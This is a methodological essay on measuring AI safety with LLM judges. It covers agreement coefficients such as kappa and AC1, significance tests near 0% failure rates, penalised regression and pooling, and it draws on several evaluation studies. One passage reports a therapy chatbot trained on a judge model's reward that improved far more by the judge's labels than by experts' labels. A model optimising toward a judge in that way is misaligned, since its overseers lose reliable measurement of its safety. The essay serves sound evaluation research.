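An audit in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, a study of refusals across languages, shows that the correction can produce an impossible negative rate. Two people labelled 185 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. After the authors settled a few unclear cases, 15 responses counted as unsafe and 170 as safe. The main judge correctly flagged 14 of the 15 and wrongly flagged 6 of the 170, a false-flag rate of 3.5%. In the full experiment, the same judge flagged only 5 of 2,691 responses from GPT-5.4-mini, one of the four models. The corrected rate for that model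 would be −3.7%, and it would still be negative if the false-flag rate were 1.6%, the lower limit of its Wilson interval.

The judge's false-flag rate on GPT-5.4-mini must have been far below 3.5%, because the judge flagged only 0.19% of that model's responses. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly every harmful request, and a plain refusal is presumably hard to mistake for help. The other three models complied more often, which gave the judge more borderline responses to misclassify. An error rate averaged over several models therefore can't be used to correct the flag rate of one of them.

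### Four ways to measure agreement

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than a check against experts, because both judges can make the same mistake. But it is easy to obtain, and when two judges disagree about a response, either at least one is wrong or they define "unsafe" differently.

Suppose a second judge labels system B's 200 responses:

| | Second judge: safe | Second judge: unsafe |
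|---|---|---|
| **First judge: safe** | 194 | 3 |
| **First judge: unsafe** | 2 | 1 |

The first judge finds 3 unsafe responses and the second finds 4, for rates of 1.5% and 2.0%. The judges agree on only one unsafe response, even though their rates are similar.

**Observed agreement** is the share of responses to which both judges give the same label: (194 + 1)/200, or 97.5%.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

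kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each judge assigned labels at random, at the rates it actually used. Both labels would be "unsafe" 1.5% × 2.0% = 0.03% of the time and "safe" 98.5% × 98.0% = 96.53% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 96.56%, and kappa is (97.5 − 96.56)/(100 − 96.56), or 0.27, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

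**Gwet's AC1** uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "unsafe" labels. Here q is 1.75%, so chance agreement is 3.4% and AC1 is (97.5 − 3.4)/(100 − 3.4), or 0.97.

**Agreement on each label** gives one figure for "unsafe" and another for "safe". The "unsafe" figure is twice the number of items both judges labeled "unsafe", divided by the total number of "unsafe" labels from both judges. Here that is 2 × 1/(3 + 4), or 0.29. The same calculation for "safe" gives 2 × 194/(197 + 196), or 0.99.

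The next table shows how much these figures change when the second judge changes its label on one response. In the left-hand column, it changes the label on the response that both judges had flagged from "unsafe" to "safe". In the right-hand column, it flags one of the two responses that only the first judge had flagged.

| | No shared "unsafe" label | One shared (the example) | Two shared |
|---|---|---|---|
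| Observed agreement | 97.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Agreement on "safe" | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Changing a single label shifts kappa and agreement on "unsafe" a great deal but hardly moves the other three figures. Those three are stable because the 194 easy responses dominate them.

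### The kappa paradox

In *High agreement but low kappa* (1990), Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa, the first being that judges can agree on nearly every item and still have a low kappa when one label dominates. If the two judges had the same five disagreements but both said "unsafe" for 97 responses and "safe" for 98, observed agreement would still be 97.5%, but kappa would be 0.95 instead of 0.27.

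The second paradox is that kappa can rise when the judges differ more in how often they use a label. The effect is tiny when rates are near 0%. If all five disagreements in the example were items that only the second judge flagged, kappa would rise from 0.273 to 0.280.

Gwet responded in 2008 by replacing kappa's estimate of chance agreement. Kappa treats every label as a possible random draw, even though most responses are easy to label and judges have good reason to call them safe. In Gwet's model, judges guess only on some items, and two judges who guess between two labels agree half the time. The model estimates the share of guesses as 4q(1 − q), which is 100% when the labels divide evenly and close to 0% when one label dominates. Chance agreement in AC1 is half that share, or 2q(1 − q).

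AC1's weak point is its assumption that judges rarely guess when one label dominates. Near 0%, this assumption keeps AC1 high almost regardless of what the judges do. If the second judge ignored the responses and flagged three of the 200 at random, AC1 would still average about 0.97, while kappa would average 0. A program that called every response safe would have 98.5% observed agreement with the first judge and an AC1 of 0.98. Both figures are higher than the real second judge's, even though that judge found one of the same unsafe responses and the program found none.

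Kappa would be 0 for that program, as would agreement on "unsafe". When nearly all responses are safe, these two figures are usually close, as with 0.27 and 0.29 in the example. So when the unsafe rate is near 0%, a low kappa usually means that the judges mostly flagged different responses. Kappa can still be high when labels are skewed. If both judges had flagged the same three responses and the second judge had flagged one more, kappa would be 0.85. In the human audit of the multilingual study, only about 8% of responses were unsafe, but the two annotators' kappa for that label was 0.96, because they both labeled the same 14 responses "unsafe" and disagreed on one other.

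### Low kappa as a product of skewed labels

When the rate of unsafe responses is near 0% or 100%, a low kappa can mean that the judges are poor or that the material gives them too few chances to agree on the rare label. To help separate these explanations, suppose two judges each catch 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results when this pair labels responses from systems with different true rates.

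| True unsafe rate | Observed agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Share of one judge's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 91% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.98 | 0.42 | 48% |
| 0.4% | 98.0% | 0.98 | 0.24 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 98.0% | 0.98 | 0.14 | 15% |

The judges are equally good in every row, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14. Using kappa to grade the judges would be misleading in the last three rows, so Feinstein and Cicchetti's complaint is fair. But the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, shown in the right-hand column, also falls. At a true rate of 0.2%, only about one in seven is correct, so readers have good reason to doubt the few "unsafe" labels they see. AC1 rises slightly as those labels become less trustworthy.

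Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, argue that skew is to blame. To separate requests for working malicious software from requests for harmful knowledge, they had five judge models label each of 6,675 prompts as "code" or "knowledge". The prompts came from eight public collections, and in four of them almost every prompt was a request for code. Here are the results for those four and two of the mixed collections. Agreement is the average share of judge pairs that gave a prompt the same label, and kappa is Fleiss' version, which allows more than two judges.

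| Collection | Majority label "code" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 of 320 | 98.9% | −0.01 |
| RMCBench | 473 of 473 | 97.5% | −0.01 |
| ASTRA | 1,993 of 1,995 | 92.5% | −0.02 |
| RedCode | 160 of 160 | 85.0% | −0.08 |
| CySecBench | 702 of 1,820 | 83.9% | 0.66 |
| AdvBench | 123 of 520 | 96.3% | 0.91 |

RedCode and CySecBench have nearly the same agreement but very different kappas. Young and Moody treat kappa as uninformative for the four skewed collections and report average agreement there instead. Their best evidence comes from the two mixed collections, where the same judges with the same instructions reached kappas of 0.66 and 0.91. This shows that the judges can tell the two kinds of request apart when both are present.

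The judges' agreement on RedCode was 85%, but no two judges labeled the same prompt "knowledge". All five said "code" for 100 prompts, and on each of the other 60, four said "code" and one said "knowledge". If the 60 "knowledge" votes had fallen at random, about eight prompts would have received two or more. The majority labels are secure because at least four judges supported each one, but the minority votes don't help identify requests for knowledge in this collection, and kappa correctly reflects this.

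The same thing happened near the opposite limit in *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), a small study in which an automated attacker tried to make a weak model fail at reasoning, following instructions and using tools. Three judge models checked for failures, and 90% to 97% of each judge's verdicts were "fail". Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of cases, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11. These percentages are consistent with 30 test cases, not the 45 in the final study, and with 30 cases they imply that no two judges passed the same response.

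Khandelwal attributes the low kappas to skew, but concedes that the judges agree mainly because failures are so common. Khandelwal also counted the split verdicts by type of task and found none on reasoning, two on tool use and five on following instructions. This breakdown is more useful than either coefficient because it shows other researchers which kind of response needs a clearer definition or a human check.

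Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) report both coefficients in *DistressBench*, which tests how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and three judge models decided by majority whether a reply met each one. The paper adds AC1 to kappa because some criteria almost always had the same answer. For example, replies included a safety disclaimer only about 5% of the time, but met the criteria on avoiding moralising about 90% of the time.

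| | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge panel with individual clinicians | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.64 | 0.69 |

By both measures, the panel agreed with the clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with each other. Kappa and AC1 are close here because the figures pool criteria that replies usually meet with criteria they usually miss, so the combined labels are not very skewed. The two could be far apart for a single criterion that only 5% of replies meet. Rein and colleagues caution against concluding that the panel is more expert than the clinicians, since a majority vote of three judges smooths out errors that remain in a single clinician's labels.

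### Low kappa as real disagreement

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* describes a study in which six judge models rated the same chatbot answers. Some answers responded to requests about violence and similar harms, and others to requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of judges. A low alpha in this study had a cause unrelated to arithmetic.

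Pairs of judges agreed on whether the advice was safe 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the language, but alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the answers unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges labeled most of them safe. The judges disagreed about what "safe" means, and a coefficient that stays high when one label dominates could easily hide that. For the violence requests, agreement was around 90% and alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61.

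But some near-zero values in the same study do come from skew. When one judge, Command-A, assessed whether the chatbot had refused to give advice, its labels for the same answer in different languages matched 99.89% of the time, yet alpha was 0.00. The study recommends reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement together, and these two cases support that, because a near-zero coefficient needs a different explanation when raw agreement is 75% than when it is 99.9%.

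In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) tested therapy chatbots on simulated patients and had licensed practitioners flag four kinds of safety violation, such as giving medical advice or failing to respond to signs of abuse. A judge model flagged violations in the same conversations. Because violations can be rare, Huang and colleagues regard raw accuracy as uninformative and report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the practitioners also raised, and recall is the share of the practitioners' flags that the judge also raised.

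| Violation, in 97 conversations | Experts flagged | Judge flagged | Both flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of self-harm or harm to others not addressed | 26 | 52 | 21 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Abuse not addressed | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Functional impairment not addressed | 43 | 70 | 38 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Medical advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The abuse row shows why accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when the rate of abuse is near 0%. The judge was right about 92 of 97 conversations (95%). A judge that never flagged abuse would have been right about 95 of them (98%) but would have missed both real cases. The actual judge's AC1 is 0.94, and its kappa is 0.43.

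Skew can't explain the other disagreements. The experts found unaddressed functional impairment in 44% of conversations, so neither label dominated, but the judge agreed with them on only 62%. Across all four categories, the judge raised 129 flags and the experts 71, so the judge's rate would be nearly twice the experts' rate. Huang and colleagues accept the false flags because a missed violation in therapy is much worse than an unnecessary alarm. That is sensible for a screening tool, but the judge's rate would need to be corrected before anyone used it to estimate how often violations occur.

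Using precision and recall means treating the experts' labels as correct, which is a strong assumption when only one practitioner labelled most of the conversations. Experts can also disagree about the standard. In Rein and colleagues' study, clinicians agreed least, at 75.1%, on whether a reply had recognised the crisis. Some wanted the reply to name the person's distress, while others accepted a reply that recognised it without saying so. A clearer instruction might settle that question, but adding clinicians or using a better coefficient would not.

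When neither judge is clearly right, agreement on "unsafe" is the better measure because it treats them alike. It equals the F1 score, which machine-learning researchers use to combine precision and recall. In Huang and colleagues' results, the F1 score over all four categories is 0.61.

### When no one flags anything

If both judges call all 200 of system A's responses safe, observed agreement is 100% and AC1 is 1. Kappa and agreement on "unsafe" are both undefined because each works out to 0/0. *Code as a Weapon* has the same problem with MalwareBench and RMCBench. An earlier panel of five judges and the new panel both put every prompt in the "code" category, so kappa between the two panels is undefined. Undefined values like these are one reason some researchers report only percent agreement when every label is the same.

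Perfect agreement of this kind provides little evidence that the judges would recognise an unsafe response. Researchers can test this by planting unsafe responses. No chatbot gave medical advice in the natural conversations that Huang and colleagues collected, so they inserted a sentence of medical advice, such as a named drug with a dose, into 30 of them. The judge flagged all 30 altered conversations and none of the originals.

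The judge caught all 30 planted violations, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 10% of such cases. Planted violations may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because the researchers wrote them from templates. But the test does show that the judge can flag medical advice, which the 97 natural conversations could not show.

### Which figures to report together

The most useful thing to publish for each system is a table of four counts: both judges "safe", both "unsafe", and the two kinds of disagreement. Readers can calculate any agreement coefficient from this table. A coefficient pooled across all systems can hide the fact that a judge works well on one system and badly on another.

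Along with the counts, a report should give observed agreement and the agreement on each label. Agreement matters most on the rarer label, which is "unsafe" when the unsafe rate is near 0% and "safe" when it is near 100%. If the report also includes a chance-corrected coefficient, it should give both kappa and AC1, since either alone can mislead. In the running example, a reader who saw only kappa might think the judges were careless, while one who saw only AC1 would think their few "unsafe" labels were reliable.

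These figures are uncertain too. In the example, the judges flagged six responses between them, but both flagged only one of the six. The Wilson interval for that share runs from 3% to 56%. With so few flags, evaluators can have an expert read all six responses and publish the verdicts. An expert should also read a random sample of the responses that both judges called safe, because two lenient judges can miss the same violation.

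### Changing the judge: levels and contrasts

The multilingual study has the clearest evidence on how changing the judge affects results. In a pilot before the main experiment, two judge models each labelled every response for whether the model had refused and whether it had given useful help with the harmful request ("unsafe compliance").

| Pilot responses from | Kappa, refusal | Kappa, unsafe compliance |
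|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.955 | 0.471 |
| DeepSeek | 0.951 | 0.213 |

On refusal, the judges disagreed about 49 of Gemini's 2,376 responses. The disagreements split almost evenly, 25 one way and 24 the other, so the refusal rate was practically the same with either judge. On unsafe compliance, nearly all the disagreements were in one direction. The main judge flagged 152 responses as unsafe (6.4%), and the second flagged 413 (17.4%).

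Skew explains little of this disagreement for Gemini. The judges agreed on 88.6% of its responses, and their agreement on "unsafe" was 0.52. A third judge labelled a subsample and disagreed with the main judge about 53 responses, and the second judge agreed with the third on 42 of them. The main judge apparently required more practical detail before calling a response unsafe. Skew probably matters more for DeepSeek, since the main judge labelled only about 1% of its pilot responses unsafe.

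In the main experiment, kappa for unsafe compliance was 0.88 for both models. DeepSeek's unsafe rate had risen to 4.4%, and the judges now read complete responses instead of at most 4,000 characters. The researchers say the higher rate plausibly improved agreement, but they did not separate its effect from that of the other changes.

The choice of judge nearly tripled the pilot's unsafe rate for Gemini, a difference of 11 percentage points, but it had much less effect on comparisons. The researchers had translated either the part of a request that named the task, such as writing a script, or the part that named the harmful content. Translating the harmful content raised unsafe compliance by 11.5 points with the main judge and by 9.9 points with the second, a difference of less than 2 points.

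Contrasts are steadier because a judge who is generally stricter or more lenient shifts both sides of a comparison. If the judge's miss rate and false-flag rate are the same for both sides, the measured difference in percentage points is the true difference multiplied by (catch rate − false-flag rate). The ratio of two low rates is not steadied in this way, as the rates of 1.18% and 1.36% showed.

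This finding counts against relying on absolute rates alone. A reported unsafe-response rate of 6.4% depends partly on the judge. For example, the judge models rated Afrasyab's medical chatbots as safer than the stricter clinician did. Reports should at least give the judge's name and instructions with each rate, and preferably a second judge's rate. A comparison of two systems by the same judge is often more reliable than either system's rate.

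The advantage of contrasts was smaller in the main experiment, however. Changing the judge raised the overall unsafe rate from 6.9% to 8.5% for Gemini and from 4.4% to 5.5% for DeepSeek, and it moved the main contrasts by a similar amount, up to 1.1 percentage points. These small shifts changed some of the significance results. With the main judge, none of the four main contrasts in refusal was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (lowest p = 0.065). With the second judge, two were significant (p = 0.017 and p = 0.025), although no estimate had moved by more than 0.6 points.

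Rein and colleagues also found that replacing all three judges on their panel hardly changed the ranking of the 25 models, with a rank correlation of 0.996. But comparisons lose this stability when a judge's errors differ between the systems, which is likely if developers have trained one of them to score well with that judge. Huang and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot using their judge's scores as the reward. Experts and the judge then assessed the same 20 conversations from before the training and 20 from after it. The average violation rate fell from 38% to 13% by the judge's labels, but only to 20% by the experts' labels, so the judge overstated the improvement, at least in this small sample.

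Near 0%, even a small shift in the rate from one judge to another can be as large as the difference between systems. In the multilingual study, the main judge labelled 5 of GPT-5.4-mini's 2,691 responses unsafe and the second judge labelled 19, but they agreed on only one of these. Observed agreement was 99.2%, AC1 was 0.99 and kappa was 0.08. Both judges' results support the conclusion that this model rarely gave harmful help. But its unsafe rate was almost four times as high with the second judge, and the study advises against ranking it against the other models by that rate. In the running example, a shift of 1.1 points would be most of the 1.5-point difference between system A and system B.

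## When to test after all, or change the evaluation

A significance test can still be useful near 0% or 100% if the systems have failed often enough. If system A gives 20 unsafe responses in 20,000 and system B gives 40, the rates are only 0.1% and 0.2%, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01. With fewer failures, researchers can choose a less conservative test, combine results from several categories, or change the evaluation so that the systems fail more often. A less conservative test has few drawbacks, but the other two options change what the published number means.

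### When a test is worth running

A significance test needs enough failures, about 70 in total if one system fails twice as often as the other. In a paired comparison, it needs enough discordant pairs, which are items where only one of the two systems fails. If three-quarters of these pairs favour the same system, McNemar's exact test needs about 30 of them for 80% power.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package that emphasises intervals and effect sizes but still provides p-values because many journals and researchers expect them. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That minimum is sensible for ordinary scores but helps little near 0%, where even 200 items may contain only three failures.

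A p-value is also easier to interpret if the researchers chose one comparison and one test before seeing the data. They then don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, and readers don't have to wonder how many other tests the researchers tried.

Perhaps the best reason to run a test is that someone has to make the same decision repeatedly. Suppose a developer compares each weekly release with the previous one and investigates whenever the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. If the releases never really differ, a valid test will cause at most two or three needless investigations a year on average. The 0.05 level does not limit how many harmful changes the developer will miss, so a developer who is more worried about those should run a non-inferiority test instead.

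### What Barnard's and Boschloo's tests gain

Fisher's test takes the total number of unsafe responses as given, although in a safety evaluation nobody fixes that total in advance. Barnard's test lets it vary:

1. Assume that both systems have the same unsafe rate p, and calculate the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one.
2. Repeat this for every p between 0 and 1.
3. Take the largest of these probabilities as the p-value.

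Taking the largest p-value keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% whatever the true rate is. Versions of Barnard's test differ in how they rank results by extremeness. A common version uses the z-statistic with a pooled rate. Boschloo's test ranks results by Fisher's p-value, and its own p-value is never larger than Fisher's.

*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) explains that tests of this kind are generally more powerful than Fisher's because they are less discrete. The paper also discusses a simpler adjustment, the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The table shows approximate two-sided p-values for 200 responses per system.

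| Test | 0 against 3 | 0 against 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Boschloo | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Fisher, mid-p version | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Barnard, pooled z-statistic | 0.10 | 0.03 |

None of these tests makes 0 against 3 significant. With 0 against 5, the result depends on the test.

The mid-p version can exceed the 5% false-alarm rate. In one set of calculations that Fay and Hunsberger review, it typically stayed within 5% for 90% to 95% of the 3,125 combinations of sample size and true rate. They consider it a good approximation when a strict guarantee of staying within 5% isn't vital. For more power while keeping that guarantee, they recommend a Barnard-style test that ranks results by the one-sided mid-p value.

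The more powerful tests can behave oddly too. Fay and Hunsberger give an example in which one group has 5 successes in 9 and the other has 7 in 7, and one version of the test gives p = 0.0496. If the second group then has an eighth success, the evidence for a difference is stronger, but the p-value rises to 0.0510 and the difference is no longer significant.

Barnard's and Boschloo's tests are for independent sets of responses. When both systems have answered the same prompts, McNemar's test applies instead, and its mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.125 for three discordant pairs in the same direction and 0.03 for five.

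### Firth's penalised regression

In logistic regression, the coefficient for a system with no unsafe responses has no finite estimate. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* notes that programs stop the fitting process at different points, so two research groups could publish different coefficients from the same data.

Firth's method adds a penalty to the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the data under given coefficients:

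penalised log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ log |I|

Here |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data would determine the coefficients. For two systems it is proportional to p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B). As the estimate of p_A approaches zero, the logarithm of this product goes to minus infinity, which keeps the final estimate above zero. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* notes that Firth's method always provides finite coefficients.

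With only two systems, the penalty has the same effect as adding half an unsafe and half a safe response to each. In the running example, A's estimated rate becomes 0.5/201, or 0.25%, and B's becomes 3.5/201, or 1.74%. B's estimated odds of an unsafe response are about seven times A's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to more than 900, and the p-value is about 0.11. The estimated ratio is finite but still very imprecise.

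The method is more useful when a regression has several factors, such as system, language and request type, and only one group has no failures. Without the penalty, that group can make the whole analysis unusable. *Aggregation-Sensitive Mortality Associations and Firth Penalized Logistic Regression After Hip Fracture Surgery*, a medical study of a rare outcome, uses intervals from the penalised likelihood where the software allows, because intervals based on the standard error can be unreliable with sparse data.

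Firth's method also pulls predicted rates towards 50%. In the example, the two estimated rates average 1.0%, while the observed average is 0.75%. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, a protocol for a simulation study, specifies a correction to the intercept that removes this bias. The protocol also gives a simple check for infinite estimates. If any coefficient has an extremely large standard error, at least one estimate is probably infinite.

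### Pooling categories with a hierarchical model

A safety evaluation may have thousands of responses in total but only 20 in each of many categories. Researchers can analyse each category separately, which leaves very wide intervals, or combine them all, which hides the differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe the framework that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, developed for this purpose. In simplified form, for category j with n_j responses and k_j failures:

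- k_j follows a binomial distribution with rate p_j
- the log odds of p_j are θ_j
- the θ_j come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ

The categories share μ and σ. The software estimates both from all the data, starting from a prior, which is a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. If the categories have similar results, σ will be small and the model will pull each category's estimate strongly towards the average, an effect called shrinkage.

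To see the effect in a simpler calculation, suppose the other categories suggest an average unsafe rate of 5% and are similar enough that this average counts as much as 40 extra prompts with two failures. The pooled estimate for a category with 20 prompts is then (failures + 2)/60.

| Failures in 20 prompts | Rate from the category alone | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
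| 4 | 20% | 10% |

For a category with no failures, the pooled 95% interval is about 0.4% to 9.1%, compared with a Wilson interval of 0% to 16.1% for the category alone. Pooling therefore makes the result much more precise if the categories are alike. If they aren't, the pooled estimate can be too high or too low. A category whose true failure rate is zero gets an estimate of 3.3%, which comes entirely from the other categories. The last row is more worrying for safety, because pooling halves the measured rate in the one category where the system fails often.

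The prior matters most where there are few failures. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior for the spread between categories that favours values of σ around 0.1 or below. With σ = 0.1 and a typical rate of 1%, a category one standard deviation above the average would have a rate of only 1.1%. They had enough data to outweigh this prior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Twenty safe responses would be too few to outweigh it.

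The prior for the overall rate can matter too. The same example centres it on 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log odds before a further allowance for spread. Without that allowance, the prior puts 95% of its probability between about 12% and 88%, which is reasonable for many ability tests but not for a well-defended system. Combined only with a result of 0 failures in 20, it would give an estimated unsafe rate of about 10%. With 0 in 200, the estimate would still be about 2%, roughly the upper limit of the Wilson interval.

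Luettgau and colleagues recommend basing priors on experience with similar systems and checking what results they imply before fitting the model. For a safety evaluation, that would mean a prior centred on a much lower rate. Researchers should also publish the raw counts for each category beside the pooled estimates, and repeat the analysis with a larger spread to see which conclusions change.

Luettgau and colleagues' framework also treats two systems as equivalent when one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but this rule fails when rates are near 0% or 100%. Two systems that each had 0 failures in 20 trials would have identical intervals and so count as equivalent, even if one's true failure rate were ten times the other's. An equivalence test with a stated margin avoids this problem.

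The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that the framework effectively handled tasks that models always or never solved. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of AI agents, where most tasks had a success rate of 0% or 100% over repeated attempts. The best-fitting statistical model gave each task its own success rate. This represents the uncertainty better, but it can't reveal a difference between systems on tasks where they all perform the same. According to the full paper, such tasks are probably saturated or too difficult to distinguish systems well.

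*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simpler methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data, which is useful when each attempt is expensive. But a strong prior makes estimates stable whether or not it is right, so stability alone doesn't justify pooling when a category has no failures.

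### Harder items and graded severity

If two systems almost never fail, researchers can write harder requests on which the systems fail more often. If these raised the failure rates from 1% and 2% to 10% and 20%, a test for a difference would need about 200 responses per system instead of about 2,300.

The choice of items can bias the comparison, however. If researchers keep only the requests on which system A failed in a pilot, A will tend to look worse than B, partly because some of its failures happened by chance. They can avoid this by using a third system to select items, or a rule that doesn't depend on the results. The new rate also applies only to difficult requests. A system that fails on 20% of them may fail on almost none of the requests that ordinary users send, and the system that does better on difficult requests may not be safer in everyday use.

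Another option is to grade the severity of each response, since two responses that a judge would label safe may still differ a good deal. But graded scores can also cluster at one end of the scale. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored text from four language models with Detoxify, a program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score was about 0.003, so Zhou studied the highest scores, using a "tail index" that measures how quickly extreme scores become rarer.

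In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise this index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. In the pilot, only 100 scores per condition were high enough to count, fewer than the minimum of 500 that Zhou set before the full run. A standard check of the statistical model's fit did not reveal the problem.

A second problem was that one model's highest scores bunched against the upper limit of the scale, with 14% of its top 1% above 0.9. On the original scale, extreme scores seemed unusually common for all four models, but not after Zhou converted the scores to log odds. Comparing averages is less demanding than estimating a tail index, but many mildly rude responses can raise an average as much as one dangerous response.

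### Twenty attempts per item

Researchers can also send each request several times and count the item as a failure if any response is unsafe. If each attempt has probability p of an unsafe response and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^m

For 20 attempts, a rate of 1% per attempt becomes 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, and 2% becomes 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Both are well away from the limits. The usual formula for 80% power then gives

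n = 7.85 × (0.182 × 0.818 + 0.332 × 0.668)/(0.332 − 0.182)² ≈ 130 items per system

This is far fewer than 2,300, but 130 items with 20 attempts each make about 2,600 attempts. The total work has actually risen slightly.

| Attempts per item | Rates to compare | Items per system | Attempts per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 5 | 4.9% and 9.6% | 470 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 18% and 33% | 130 | 2,600 |
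| 100 | 63% and 87% | 50 | 5,000 |

The total rises because the yes-or-no label discards information by counting an item with five unsafe responses the same as an item with one. With hundreds of attempts per item, both systems would fail on nearly every item, making them hard to tell apart. Several attempts per item are therefore worthwhile mainly when good items are scarce and responses cost little to generate.

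Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. On GAIA, models tended to succeed or fail on every attempt at a task. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) finds that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent attempts would. In the extreme case, a system always fails on 1% of the items and never on the rest, so its failure rate stays at 1% after any number of attempts.

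In an intermediate case, the correlation between attempts at the same item is 0.5, about the value implied by Bugaud's results on harmful requests. If the items' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common model for such variation, 20 attempts raise the two rates only to 3.5% and 7.0%. The researchers would then need about 660 items and 13,200 attempts per system, almost six times as many attempts as sending 2,300 different requests once each.

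Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a system that always responds safely would appear to fail at least once in 20 attempts on about 18% of items.

The new rate estimates how often someone who can try 20 times will get at least one harmful response. This matters for a persistent attacker, but it does not show how often an ordinary user will get one from a single request. A gap of 15 percentage points also looks much larger than a gap of one, although the systems have not changed. Researchers should therefore also publish the rate per attempt and the number of attempts. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) criticises a similar measure used in tests of reasoning, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because its rankings of models are often unstable when there are few trials.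 The paper proposes estimating the underlying probability of success instead, with an interval.

### From the counts to the report

1. For each system, count the independent items and the items with a failure. Report both numbers with an interval, and have an expert read the responses flagged as unsafe if there are only a few.
2. If neither system failed, or both failed every time, report the limit on each rate and an interval for the difference. Claim equivalence only within a margin fixed beforehand.
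3. If one system almost never failed and the other almost always did, the counts are enough, unless there were only three or four items.
4. If there were fewer than about five failures in total, or fewer than about five discordant pairs in a paired comparison, report the difference and its interval without a test. If the decision depends on a smaller difference than the interval can exclude, collect more items or write harder ones.
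5. If there were more failures, add a p-value when the researchers had chosen the comparison in advance or need to control false alarms. Use Boschloo's or Barnard's test for independent responses and the mid-p version of McNemar's test for paired ones.
6. If the results cover many small categories, publish the counts for each one first. Add pooled estimates only with the prior stated and the results under a wider prior beside them.

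In the running example, the two systems had only three failures between them, so step 4 applies and the researchers would leave out the p-value.

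## How published evaluations made and justified the choice

Researchers give several reasons for reporting safety rates without a significance test, and only some of them concern rates near 0% or 100%. Five evaluations from 2026 illustrate most of the reasons. One of the five did run a significance test and had to add the rates afterwards.

Four of the evaluations concern health advice. Afrasyab tested how four models respond when half of a patient's last message is missing, and gave them multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam. Maw, Lupi and colleagues (*Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health*, 2026) evaluated a chatbot that asks patients about housing, food, transport and similar needs. A social worker played the patient in 27 invented cases, and three raters judged each conversation on ten yes-or-no criteria.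 Xiao, Cao and colleagues (*Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, 2026) sent three chatbots 20 messages from fictional patients with diabetes or chronic hives. Fei, Xie and colleagues (*Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling*, 2026) asked five chatbots 35 questions about thyroid eye disease, an autoimmune condition that can damage sight.

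The fifth evaluation, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested eight AI agents that operate phones. It used 684 moments from real phone sessions when the next action could do harm, such as at a payment screen.

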